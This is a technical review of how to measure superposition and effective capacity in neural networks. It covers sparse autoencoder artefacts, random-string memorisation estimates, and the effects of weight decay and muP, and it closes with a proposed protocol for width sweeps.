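Across nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more similarity than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, R_lex fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, R_lex was 0.45, and average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different senses and 0.076 for synonyms. Interpreting R_lex as a share assumes that the effects of word and meaning add up. Departures from this were below 0.04 in every model, but that limit is almost as large as the 0.041 gap between the two conditions in LLaMA-2-70B.

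The input embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any layer has processed them, had an R_lex of 0.71 to 0.89. The network's neurons had a higher R_lex than the embeddings only in the first layer of the models that read text from left to right. Much of the effect may therefore come from the input embeddings and shrink as later layers process the meaning.

Among the neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form. But every input in this test contained an ambiguous word, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary text. Correcting for word form reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one GPT-2 layer and 10.4% on average across layers. The researchers consider this a lower bound because they corrected only for the 50 strongest detectors of each word.

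Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Between 18% and 36% of the latents active for an ambiguous word failed to distinguish its senses. Enlarging the dictionary from about 32,000 latents to 128,000 barely changed this share (24.1% and 25.7% in one layer), so a shortage of latents is unlikely to be the reason.

Some of these latents may not detect word forms. One responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, and the researchers interpret it as encoding lexical form. But it was active on 47.5% of all inputs, and a latent active that often would respond to both senses of many words whatever it represents. Testing each latent on unrelated words would show whether it responds to particular word forms or is just active often.

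### Changes that come from the measuring tool

Bereska and colleagues usually give the autoencoder four times as many latents as the layer has neurons. Since F cannot exceed the number of latents, widening a layer from 64 to 128 neurons raises the maximum possible F from 256 to 512. If the autoencoder uses the extra latents to split existing features into narrower ones, F rises even though the network represents nothing new.

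Whether this happens depends on the sparsity penalty, λ. In a network with 64 hidden neurons, Bereska and colleagues varied the dictionary size from half to 16 times the layer's width. F levelled off when λ was at least 0.1, but kept growing when it was 0.01. When λ was 10, the penalty suppressed the latents altogether. Shi and colleagues cite an extreme case from Makelov and colleagues, in which the data consisted of only two clusters. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents still achieved a better combination of reconstruction and sparsity than the best dictionary of two.

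The same sparsity coefficient λ can act as a weaker penalty in a wider layer and encourage feature splitting, so fixing λ does not make layers of different widths comparable. Wider layers often have longer activation vectors, and doubling every activation quadruples the squared reconstruction error but only doubles the sparsity penalty. Rescaling the activations to a common average length before training the autoencoder avoids this problem.

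Changes to the data can also affect the autoencoder without affecting the network. Suppose two concepts occur together on 20% of inputs and never separately. If each concept has its own latent, an average of 0.4 latents are active per input. A single combined latent reduces this to 0.2 and allows equally good reconstruction. The sparsity penalty therefore favours mixing the concepts, even if the network has a separate neuron for each. Mencattini and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that how often concepts occur together determines how much the best dictionary mixes them.

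Absolute counts therefore deserve little weight. For one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues report 5,600 effective features in the text but 10,000 in a figure caption, which correspond to ψ values of about 11 and 20. They recommend using the count only to compare networks analysed in the same way. In their study of adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause errors, they divided each network's count by that of a normally trained network of the same width, so both counts had the same ceiling. On handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced the count in narrow networks and increased it in wide ones.

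### Controls

Whatever a measure finds in an untrained network comes from the architecture, the inputs or the method. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones is essential when width changes, because random directions overlap less in higher dimensions. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on networks trained to predict chess moves. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board from a trained network and 0.01 from an untrained one, so the score reflected learning. But a linear readout of an untrained network scored 0.89 at predicting whether castling was still allowed, which correlates with the move number.

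A shuffled baseline estimates how much mixing would appear by chance. Suppose a neuron that represents none of the listed concepts has a 1% chance of passing the threshold for each one. If the tests are independent, it will seem to respond to at least two concepts 9% of the time with a list of 50, and 60% of the time with a list of 200. Randomly reassigning the concept labels among the inputs and repeating the count estimates this chance rate for real neurons. For F, the researcher must shuffle each neuron's activations across inputs before training the autoencoder. Shuffling the latents afterwards doesn't change F, because F depends only on each latent's total.

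The dictionary should have the same number of latents at every width, and the comparison should be repeated with a second dictionary size to check that the networks keep the same order. Another control is a dictionary that has barely learned its directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well a language model could use a written description of a latent to predict when it would be active. Autoencoders with random or nearly random directions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, so a high score on that test is weak evidence that the directions are features of the network. Mencattini and colleagues likewise found that no widely used substitute for P clearly met the conditions they derived for a valid measure.

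Both the network and the autoencoder need several random seeds, since each adds its own variation. Evaluating the same dictionary again can also give a different score. In an audit by Chanin that Shi and colleagues describe, the standard deviation between repeated evaluations ranged from 0.2% to 23% of the score, depending on the measure. Two single evaluations had to differ by about 3.9 standard deviations for the difference to be reliable. For the noisiest measure, this means one network would have to score about 90% higher than another.

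## Nominal and effective capacity, and how to measure them

A layer's nominal capacity, such as its 200 dimensions, can be read off the architecture before training. Its effective capacity is what the architecture holds in practice under a given training procedure, and measuring it requires training networks and seeing how much they hold. Nobody had measured how many of the 200 dimensions were usable, so a defender of the capacity explanation could claim that only 79 were, but that figure is a guess.

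Researchers have measured effective capacity in bits of stored information, number of training examples fitted and number of features represented. Converting between these units requires further assumptions.

### Storing random strings

Random data makes storage easy to measure, because there is no pattern to learn and a network can only predict the data by storing it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used this to measure the capacity of small language models with the GPT-2 architecture. Their procedure has five steps:

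1. Generate N strings of S tokens (the units of text that a language model reads), choosing each token independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of V. The dataset contains N × S × log₂V bits of information. With the usual settings, V = 2,048 and S = 64, each token carries 11 bits and each string 704.
2. Train a new network on the strings. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step.
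3. Add up −log₂p over all the tokens, where p is the probability that the trained network assigns to the correct token. This is the number of bits needed to write down the dataset with the network's help. Subtract it from the total to get the number of bits the network has stored.
4. Repeat with larger datasets until the number of stored bits stops rising. Its maximum is the capacity.
5. Divide by the number of parameters.

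If an untrained network gives every token a probability of 1/2,048, encoding a token takes 11 bits and there is no saving. If training raises the probability of a correct token to ½, encoding that token takes one bit, which saves ten.

In one series, Morris and colleagues kept the number of strings at 4,096 and enlarged the dataset by lengthening them. The network had two layers, a width of 128 and about 670,000 parameters.

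| Tokens per string | Bits in the dataset (millions) | Bits stored (millions) | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| 32 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.29 | 3.4 |
| 128 | 5.77 | 2.36 | 3.5 |
| 256 | 11.53 | 2.44 | 3.5 |

With strings of up to 32 tokens, the network stored almost everything, so those rows show only that its capacity was at least 2.2 bits per parameter. The last doubling of the dataset increased storage by 3%, and most of that increase came from the few parameters the network gains when its input gets longer.

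A straight line fitted to capacity against parameter count across all the networks has a slope of 3.64, the source of the commonly quoted figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average of the individual ratios is 3.51. Those networks used bfloat16, a format with 16 bits per number. With 32 bits per number, the average rose to 3.83. Doubling the bits per number increased storage by only 9%, so numerical precision was not the main limit on what these networks could store.

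Individual networks varied more than the averages suggest. In bfloat16, they ranged from 2.86 bits per parameter for eight layers of width 32 to 3.94 for two layers of width 64. Widening a one-layer network from 64 to 256 multiplied its parameters by 7.2 but its stored bits by only 5.5. Assuming 3.6 bits per parameter would overestimate the wider network's capacity by 25%, which matters when an experiment compares widths.

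Some of the variation comes from the measurement. For the network with two layers of width 128, Morris and colleagues report 2.29, 2.39 and 2.60 million bits in different parts of the paper, and only the highest is a maximum over dataset sizes. A 10% difference between two architectures could easily disappear if the measurements were repeated.

The random-string measurements also stop at about 20 million parameters. For models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, Morris and colleagues tested capacity indirectly, by predicting how well a simple test could distinguish training texts from new ones. Where they predicted a score of 0.75, the test scored 0.66 on the smaller model and 0.71 on the larger one. Other predictions were closer, but applying the figure of 3.6 to models of this size is still an extrapolation.

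### Why the training procedure is part of the measurement

Morris and colleagues define capacity as a property of a learning algorithm, L:

Capacity(L) = max_X mem(X, L(X))

Here X is a source of data, L(X) is the network that the training algorithm produces from it, and mem is the number of bits about the data that the network contains. The definition refers to the training algorithm because the usual one, gradient descent, may not find the weights that store the most bits. The measured figure is therefore a lower bound on what the architecture could hold.

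Training time is one reason the bound may be loose. In a million steps of 2,048 strings, a network trains on each string 500,000 times if the dataset has 4,096 strings, but only about 256 times if it has eight million. The networks trained on the two largest datasets had stored less than the others when training stopped, and Morris and colleagues expected more training to bring them closer to capacity. Language models trained on each text only a few times may store far less than 3.6 bits per parameter.

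Morris and colleagues credit Arpit and colleagues with formalising, in 2017, the effective capacity of a model together with its training procedure, and with observing that it depends strongly on training time. Initialisation can matter too. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) re-examined an experiment on handwritten digits in which the initialisation scheme changed at a certain network size. By its measure, the larger, randomly initialised networks had learned less complex functions. The measure describes what a network has learned, not the most it could hold, but the result shows that networks on either side of such a change differ in more than size.

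The kind of data also affects the result. Morris and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of around two bits per parameter, which came from a different method based on factual knowledge. All of the random-string runs used Adam, so they do not show how another optimiser or strong weight decay would affect the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter.

### The largest sample a procedure can fit

A researcher who wants to know whether a network had room to fit every training example may find it more useful to count examples than bits. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure T as

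EMC(T) = max { n : E[Error_S(T(S))] ≤ ε }

S is a random sample of n labelled examples, T(S) is the network that the training procedure T produces from S, and Error_S is that network's error on S. The procedure includes the architecture, the optimiser and the length of training. Nakkiran and colleagues set ε to 0.1 as a rule of thumb, so a procedure counts as fitting a sample if its average training error is at most 10%.

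Effective model complexity rises when the same network trains for longer. Weight decay seems to change it as well. Nakkiran and colleagues trained an image classifier on data with 20% wrong labels and varied the weight decay from 0 to 0.1. The test error followed a very similar pattern to when they varied the network's size. They describe this result as preliminary, and some of the runs were unstable. They used the measure mainly to predict where double descent occurs, by comparing it with the number of training examples.

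Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured effective capacity directly. They trained a network on a small sample and, if it classified every example correctly, started again with new initial weights and a larger sample. They continued until the network failed, and reran each failed attempt with three more random seeds in case it was a fluke. Before accepting any result, they checked that the gradient was close to zero, that the loss had stabilised and that the network had not stopped at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but can still fall in some directions. Without these checks, a network that needed more training would look like one that had reached its capacity. Accepting 98% accuracy instead of 100% made no significant difference.

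The number of images a network can fit depends heavily on whether the labels are real. Convolutional networks could fit more correctly labelled images than they had parameters. They fitted far fewer with random labels, although the number still grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. A network that has learned to recognise dogs can label another dog without storing anything new about it, so random labels are a better test of storage than real labels, which also measure generalisation.

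Even with random labels, the number of examples a network can fit depends on more than storage. When Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues merged the classes of an image dataset, random labels became harder to fit. If storage were the only limit, they should have become easier to fit, because a random label carries fewer bits when there are fewer classes (3.3 bits for ten classes, 6.6 for a hundred). They suggest that having few classes forces the network to give the same label to many images that look nothing alike. It is therefore risky to compare example counts between datasets or to convert them into bits.

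Their results on training methods show that a regulariser can improve generalisation without lowering effective capacity. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a few examples, fitted more data than gradient descent on the full dataset when the labels were correct, but not when they were random. Weight decay and label smoothing, which trains the network towards less confident answers, both reduced the number of examples that networks could fit. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, improved generalisation without reducing that number, even with random labels.

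### How weight decay limits the number of features

A simple version of the toy model shows how weight decay can leave a layer with fewer features than it has room for. Suppose a feature has a dimension to itself and is active with probability p, with a strength drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. Let a be the squared length of its direction, so that the network reads the feature back as a times its true value. The average squared strength of an active feature is 4/3. If we ignore the bias and add a penalty of λa for the size of the weights, the feature contributes

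(4/3)p(1 − a)² + λa

to the total loss. The minimum is at a = 1 − 3λ/(8p), or at a = 0 if that expression is negative. The network therefore drops every feature with p below 3λ/8, even if it has dimensions to spare.

For example, take 1,000 features whose frequencies are proportional to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, with an average of one active feature per input. If the penalty λ is 0.01, only the 35 most frequent features are worth keeping, so a layer of width 100 leaves 65 dimensions unused and widening it would not help. If λ is 0.001, the cutoff allows 356 features, and the layer's width becomes the limit.

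In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found the same dependence in trained networks, where features could also share dimensions. They used 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, and counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than ½. The networks represented nearly all the features when weight decay was small (strong superposition), but only about as many features as they had dimensions when it was large (weak superposition). At a width of 39, this meant about 1,000 features versus about 39. The effect held across a range of feature frequencies.

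However, Liu and colleagues produced strong superposition with a modified optimiser, not just by reducing ordinary weight decay. Their weight-decay setting ran from 1 down to −1, and below zero the optimiser pushed every feature's direction towards a length of 1. This directly increased their measure of superposition, a count that depends on length. Their main comparison used −1 for strong superposition and 0.1 for weak. Networks with stronger superposition also had a lower loss at the same width, so the additional directions were useful. These results are good evidence that the training procedure can control superposition at a fixed width, but weaker evidence about how much superposition a network would have under an ordinary optimiser.

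The result also shows that a change to the optimiser can reduce mixing without supporting the optimisation explanation. If a mixed neuron responds to only one feature after we increase the weight decay, the network may have dropped the other feature, as happened when Elhage and colleagues penalised hidden activations. To tell whether it did, we need to report the number of represented features and the loss along with the amount of mixing.

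### Training directions and feature directions

In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) reports an apparently opposite effect, in which stronger weight decay packed a network's solution into fewer directions. Xu trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on two or three arithmetic tasks at once. The networks grokked, meaning they began to generalise long after they had fitted the training set. The quantity of interest, k\*, describes the path the weights took during training.

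To calculate k\*, Xu saved the weights at regular intervals, subtracted the initial weights and found the directions that accounted for most of the movement. Xu then rebuilt the final network from its initial weights and its movement along the top k directions. k\* is the smallest k for which the rebuilt network exceeds 90% accuracy on every task. With three tasks, k\* averaged 4.3 at a weight decay of 0.5 or 1, and 6.3 at 0.3.

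These are directions in the space of all of the network's parameters (about 315,000), whereas superposition concerns the directions of features in a layer's activations. If training moved the weights in a straight line, k\* would be at most 1, whether the final network represented five features or 500. A low k\* does not mean that the weight matrices are simple either. When Xu reduced the change in each matrix of a two-task network from 128 independent directions to 64, accuracy fell to chance. Xu calls the result a "compact superposition subspace in parameter space", but Liu and colleagues use "superposition" in a different sense. Strong weight decay could therefore reduce both k\* and the number of represented features without contradiction.

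The trend in k\* is also weak. With three tasks, the average was 5.3 at a weight decay of 0.2 and 6.0 at 0.1, both below the average at 0.3. Each average comes from three seeds, and at 0.1 the individual values were 5, 5 and 8. Networks with weaker decay also needed many more steps to generalise, and their longer paths alone may have required more directions.

### Strong weight decay when data is scarce

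Recent work on training language models with limited data uses much stronger weight decay than usual. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with repeated passes over 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on new text than one with 600 million, even with the learning rate and number of passes tuned for each size. When they also tuned the weight decay, the loss fell steadily with size. The best values were 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion.

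Strong decay may have left the large models with less room to memorise repeated text. Kim and colleagues measured loss on new text rather than stored bits, so their results are compatible with this interpretation but do not test it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), which compared weight decays of 0.1 and 1, provides some more support. With a single pass through the data, the stronger decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget and shifted the best split of the budget towards larger models. With repeated data, it reduced the estimated coefficient for overfitting by about 70%. We would expect this pattern if strong decay reduced how much each parameter could store, but it could also arise because strong decay slows learning.

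These results make it harder to design a comparison of widths. If every model has the same weight decay, the larger ones may overfit because it is too low for them. If each model has the best weight decay for its size, the training procedure changes along with the width. Reporting both comparisons is safest.

The coefficient can also be a misleading measure of how strong the decay is. In AdamW, the optimiser that Kim and colleagues used, each step shrinks the weights by the learning rate times the weight decay. When the model grew from 300 million to 600 million parameters, the best weight decay doubled, but the best learning rate fell from 0.003 to 0.001. The shrinkage per step at the peak learning rate therefore fell from 0.48% to 0.32%. The larger model was also trained for half as many passes through the data.

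Other regularisers may add to the effect of weight decay. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that randomly masking parts of the input gave further regularisation even when weight decay was already strong. As with the weight decay results, a lower loss on new text does not measure how much the model could store. The closest evidence for dropout is still the reduction in effective features that Bereska and colleagues found.

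### Measuring capacity before testing the explanation

Every combination of width and training settings in an experiment needs its own measurement of effective capacity. The researcher trains a second copy of each network with the same initialisation scheme, optimiser, learning rate, weight decay, precision and number of steps, and changes only the data. The new data should come from a separate task, because otherwise the estimate could depend on the structure it is meant to help explain.

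The calibration should also measure the resource thought to have been scarce. Random strings are suitable if that resource is parameters, and random labels if it is the capacity to fit the training set. Neither measures how many of a layer's dimensions are usable, because a network could store many bits while leaving some dimensions unused.

For the layer with 200 neurons, we could use 300 new, independent features with the same sparsity as the original 100. The sum of their capacities Cᵢ gives the number of dimensions in use. If training limits the layer to 79 dimensions, the sum should be about 79. If the original shortfall came from chance collisions, random placement would spread the 300 features over about 156 neurons, so the sum would be about 156. A sum close to 200 would mean the layer can use almost all of its dimensions, at least on this task.

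Only the first result would support the claim of 79 usable dimensions. With capacity measured at 79, the capacity explanation would predict a shortfall of about 21, and a very different shortfall would count against it.

Repeating the calibration with several seeds will show how precise the estimate is, and using a second calibration task will show how much it depends on the data. Mixing random strings into the original training data would avoid a separate run, but the strings would take up some of the capacity the experiment is meant to measure. With separate runs, the researcher can record the estimated capacity, and the shortfall it implies, before examining the structure in the original networks.

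## Adding width without changing the training

After measuring how much a network can hold, we can test the capacity explanation by widening the layer and checking whether the structure disappears. The test is fair only if everything else stays the same, and usually it doesn't. With an unchanged learning rate, a wider network's features change more at each training step, so a difference between a narrow network and a wide one could come from the extra neurons or from the altered training.

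### How width changes the training

Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies its m inputs by weights and adds up the results, where m is the width of the previous layer. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. If the signs of these changes match the signs of the inputs, and the inputs are about 1 in size, one step changes the neuron's output by about the learning rate times m. At a learning rate of 0.001, that is 0.25 for a width of 250 and 4 for a width of 4,000. The output is about 1 in size when training starts, so a step that makes a modest adjustment in the narrow network makes a change larger than the original output in the wide one.

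The obvious remedy, dividing the learning rate by m in every layer, also fails. Liu and Gu (2026) explain in *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* that training then becomes "lazy" in the limit of very wide networks, meaning the features barely change from their random initial state.

Either problem can lead a researcher to the wrong explanation. In the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, a higher learning rate produced more monosemantic neurons at the same loss. A wide network with an unchanged learning rate might become less mixed for this reason alone, and a researcher would credit the extra neurons. In a lazy network, the neurons keep the mixtures they had at initialisation, so the mixing would persist no matter how many spare neurons there were. The researcher would then wrongly reject the capacity explanation.

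### Maximal update parameterisation

Yang and Hu introduced maximal update parameterisation (μP) in 2021 to avoid both problems. It sets each layer's initial weights and learning rate so that one training step changes the features by a similar amount at every width. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) compares μP with the standard parameterisation for AdamW, the variant of Adam with weight decay. The table shows how each quantity scales with the width m.

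| Part of the network | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 1 | 1 | 1/m | 1 |
| Hidden weights | 1/m | 1/m | 1/m | 1/m |
| Output weights | 1/m | 1/m² | 1/m | 1/m |
| Normalisation gains | none | none | 1/m | 1 |

The standard parameterisation uses one learning rate for all layers, and in the table that rate has the scaling that the hidden layers need. μP also divides attention scores by the head dimension, rather than by its square root as in the standard parameterisation.

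The embeddings are a lookup table, so they involve no sum over m inputs, and dividing their learning rate by m slows their training for no benefit. Kalra and Barkeshli trained transformers with all 16 combinations of the four differences between the standard parameterisation and μP. Raising the embedding learning rate was enough for the best learning rate to transfer between widths about as well under the standard parameterisation as under μP. A researcher who can make only one correction should therefore raise the embedding learning rate.

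The table doesn't apply to every architecture. For a type of network with learned gates that control what it remembers, Liu and Gu found that the learning rate of the gating weights should scale as 1/√m. The table also doesn't cover changes in training length. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that with μP, the best peak learning rate transferred across widths, but longer runs still needed a lower one. If the wider networks in a sweep also train for longer, their learning rate needs a separate correction.

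### Weight decay and output scale

μP relies on an assumption about how strongly the weight updates line up with a layer's inputs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested it by writing the relative change in a layer's outputs Y as a product:

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = A × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

Here W is the layer's weight matrix and A, the alignment ratio, compares how well the updates and the existing weights line up with the inputs. μP assumes that A grows as √m, but when Kosson and colleagues trained language models, this held only briefly. A then fell to about 1 in both the narrow and the wide networks, so keeping their features changing at the same rate required the same relative weight changes in both.

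Late in training, the relative change in the weights settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Suppose we make a network 16 times wider and follow μP by dividing η by 16. The result depends on what we do with λ:

| Rule for weight decay | Change in λ | Relative weight change late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | ×1 | ×0.25 |
| Proportional to √m | ×4 | ×0.5 |
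| Proportional to m | ×16 | ×1 |

Kosson and colleagues found that the linear rule, unlike the constant rule, kept feature movement equal across widths. *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026) also uses the linear rule but notes that other researchers have proposed reducing weight decay as networks widen.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed the square-root rule in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* to keep the size of each layer's output, relative to its input, the same at every width. They found that a weight matrix's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch an input, grew roughly as √(η/λ) × m^0.75. If η is proportional to 1/m, making λ proportional to √m keeps this value constant. The two rules hold different quantities constant, and both groups report that the best learning rate transferred well in similar language models.

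The choice of weight decay rule matters more for studying learned structure than for tuning, because weight decay also affects how many features a network represents. It would be safest to run the sweep with each rule and rely only on conclusions that hold under both.

The scale of the network's output is easier to overlook. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) divided the output by a constant γ, which they varied from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. Networks with a small γ were lazy, while those with a larger γ learned features. Under μP, how much the features move depends on γ but not on width. In an older scheme, the neural tangent parameterisation, leaving the output unscaled is equivalent to setting γ = 1/√m, where m is the width. Widening such a network from 64 to 4,096 neurons therefore cuts γ from 0.125 to 0.016, so the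 wide network learns its features less, even if the experimenter meant to change only the width.

### When narrow networks fall behind

μP lets us see what width does when the training is roughly comparable. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained image classifiers and language models of many widths in this way, mostly on data that they did not repeat. Early in training, networks above a certain width had nearly identical loss curves. They also made similar predictions on individual test examples, and their internal representations became more alike as width increased.

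How long the agreement lasted depended on the task. On CIFAR-5m, a set of about five million small images, networks with a width of 128 matched wider ones for a full pass through the data. On ImageNet, which is harder, networks needed a width of about 512 to stay close for four passes. Language models trained on one pass through a collection of Wikipedia articles needed a width of about 4,000. Networks below these widths followed the common curve at first, then fell behind, and the narrower ones fell behind earlier.

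A shortage of width should produce this pattern. Suppose a network with unlimited width would learn 50 features in the first 1,000 steps, 100 in 4,000 and 200 in 16,000, and that each feature needs its own dimension. A network of width 50 would keep up for 1,000 steps and then have no dimensions left for new features, while one of width 100 would keep up for 4,000. Extra dimensions make no difference until a network is full, whereas a badly scaled learning rate affects training from the first step.

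Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of many narrow networks that had started from different random weights, which removes most of the variation due to initialisation. The average was better than a single narrow network but worse than a single wide one, so unlucky initial weights do not fully explain the gap between narrow and wide networks.

However, the narrow networks may have been learning slowly rather than running out of capacity. In a simplified model, Vyas and colleagues found that narrower networks had more of the task in components that took longer to learn, and they found a similar difference in trained image classifiers. Suppose both networks start with a loss of 1, and slow components account for 0.1 of it in the wide network and 0.2 in the narrow one. Once both have learned everything else, the gap is close to 0.1. But if the slow components decay at the same rate in both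 networks, the gap shrinks to 0.002 by the time 2% of the slow components' error remains. A gap caused by limited capacity would not close like this, so training the narrow networks for much longer would distinguish the two explanations.

Kosson and colleagues found that μP's assumption about alignment fails after the early part of training, so features may later move at unequal rates even if the loss curves agree at first. Some late divergence could therefore come from the training rules. Measuring the relative change in each layer's outputs throughout the run would show whether the rates differed.

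Repeating the data makes the comparison harder to interpret, so a width sweep should use fresh data if possible. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many passes over 200,000 images, the training losses did not converge even at the largest widths they tried. With 50,000 images and half of the labels wrong, some averages of narrow networks beat averages of wider ones.

### How fast the loss falls with width

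Where results differed between widths, Vyas and colleagues fitted the loss after a fixed amount of training with the formula C/m^β + D, where m is the width and D is the loss that would remain at infinite width. The fit was excellent, but β differed between ImageNet and the language task and was not close to 1 in either case.

Liu and colleagues found a more uniform pattern in their toy model. With 10,240 features, widths from 8 to 1,024 and strong superposition, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width. The fitted exponents were between 0.89 and 1.01 for three very different distributions of feature frequency. With weak superposition, the loss depended on the frequencies of the features the network dropped. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the exponent in this weak case is about α − 1.

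They then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted one exponent across all four for how loss falls with width, with a separate constant for each pair of family and test dataset, and obtained 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for the Chinchilla models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, so if tokens are the relevant features, weak superposition would make the loss fall very slowly with width. The measured exponents are good evidence against weak superposition with tokens as the features.

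They are much weaker evidence that width alone lowered the loss, because larger models in these families are also deeper. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as m^2.52, where m is the width. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to m² times the number of layers, so the number of layers must grow as about m^0.52, or about 43% for each doubling of width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss depends on depth and suggest that this part may fall at a similar rate.

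An exponent near 1 can also arise without a shortage of dimensions. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier model in which many parameters perform the same task with independent noise, so averaging over more of them reduces the error as 1/m. This applies mainly when the network has more parameters than it needs.

### Interference falls even between random directions

The most direct sign of a shortage of dimensions would seem to be interference that falls as the layer widens. But random directions also overlap less in a wider layer. Take two random unit vectors, u and v, in m dimensions, and rotate the coordinates so that v lies along the first axis. The squared overlap (u·v)² is then u₁², the square of u's first coordinate. The squares of all m coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they have the same average, so

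E[(u·v)²] = 1/m

Doubling the width halves the average squared overlap, even if the network has learned nothing.

To count as evidence of scarcity, the overlaps have to depart from this baseline. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, with n larger than m, the lowest possible average squared overlap is (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). Once m reaches n, it is zero. With 100 features, the two values are:

| Width m | Random directions | Lowest possible |
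|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 90 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0 |

If a network needs to keep its features apart and only a shortage of dimensions prevents it, the overlaps should follow the right-hand column and vanish at a width of 100. If they keep halving each time the width doubles beyond 100, something other than a shortage of dimensions is causing them.

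Liu and colleagues measured the overlaps between the vectors that a language model's output layer uses for different tokens. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. In language models, random vectors would give almost the same average as the best possible arrangement. With 50,000 tokens and 1,000 dimensions, the averages would be 0.00100 and 0.00098, and no realistic measurement could tell these apart.

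The variation between overlaps is more informative. The variance is zero if every pair of vectors overlaps by the same absolute amount, as in the most even arrangements, while the overlaps between random vectors differ from pair to pair. Liu and colleagues found that the overlaps between the best-represented features in their toy models usually varied much less than those between random vectors, except when a few features were far more frequent than the rest. This shows that training had arranged the vectors to limit interference, but not whether more width would have removed it altogether.

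### Size and single neurons in vision models

If neurons mix features because there are too few neurons, larger models should have neurons that are easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people could understand individual units in nine vision models with two common interpretability methods. Interpretability did not improve with model or dataset size, and the newest models seemed less interpretable than older ones.

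This counts against the simple claim that adding neurons will make a network's units easier to understand, but it doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the nine models also differed in other ways. A larger model may also represent more features, which would leave it as short of neurons as before. A unit can also be hard for people to understand even if it represents only one feature.

The theory of wide networks gives another reason why size might not help. Under μP, it predicts that the neurons in a sufficiently wide layer behave like independent draws from a single distribution that no longer changes with width. Vyas and colleagues found that the distribution of the neurons' inputs after training was very similar across widths. If the same is true of the features that each neuron responds to, the share of mixed neurons will level off as the layer widens, possibly well above zero.

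### A protocol for a width sweep

1. Choose at least six widths, each double the last, with the predicted threshold near the middle, and add one width just below the threshold and one just above it. For 100 known features, this could mean 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, plus 80 and 125. With only two or three widths, a sharp break looks the same as a smooth decline.
2. Keep the depth, batch size, number of steps, order of the data and output scale γ the same. Record the relative change in each layer's outputs during training.
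3. Use μP, but check it by varying the learning rate in factors of two at the narrowest, middle and widest settings. Following Kalra and Barkeshli, we can approximate the loss near the best rate as its minimum plus ½Hδ², where δ is the number of doublings away from the best rate and H measures how sharply the loss rises. If H is 0.02, being wrong by one doubling costs 0.01, so a gap of 0.01 between two widths means nothing.
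4. Decide beforehand whether to tune for training loss or for loss on new data. In image classifiers, Kosson and colleagues found that as width increased, smaller feature changes gave the best training loss, while larger ones gave the best validation loss.
5. Train about five seeds at each width. With the 100 features placed at random on 200 neurons, the shortfall varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 3, so the average of five runs has a standard error of about 1.3. That is easily precise enough to tell the expected 21 from zero.
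6. Measure the same structure in untrained networks of every width, and compare overlaps with 1/m.
7. Continue training the narrow networks for at least four times as long, to see whether the gap in loss closes.

If limited width causes the structure, the shortfall should be zero from the predicted threshold onwards. Extra width should stop lowering the loss at about that width, and narrower networks should leave the common loss curve earlier. If chance collisions are the cause, the shortfall should keep shrinking past the threshold, to about 6 at a width of 800. A shortfall that levels off above zero would suggest that the cause is the training procedure or the data.

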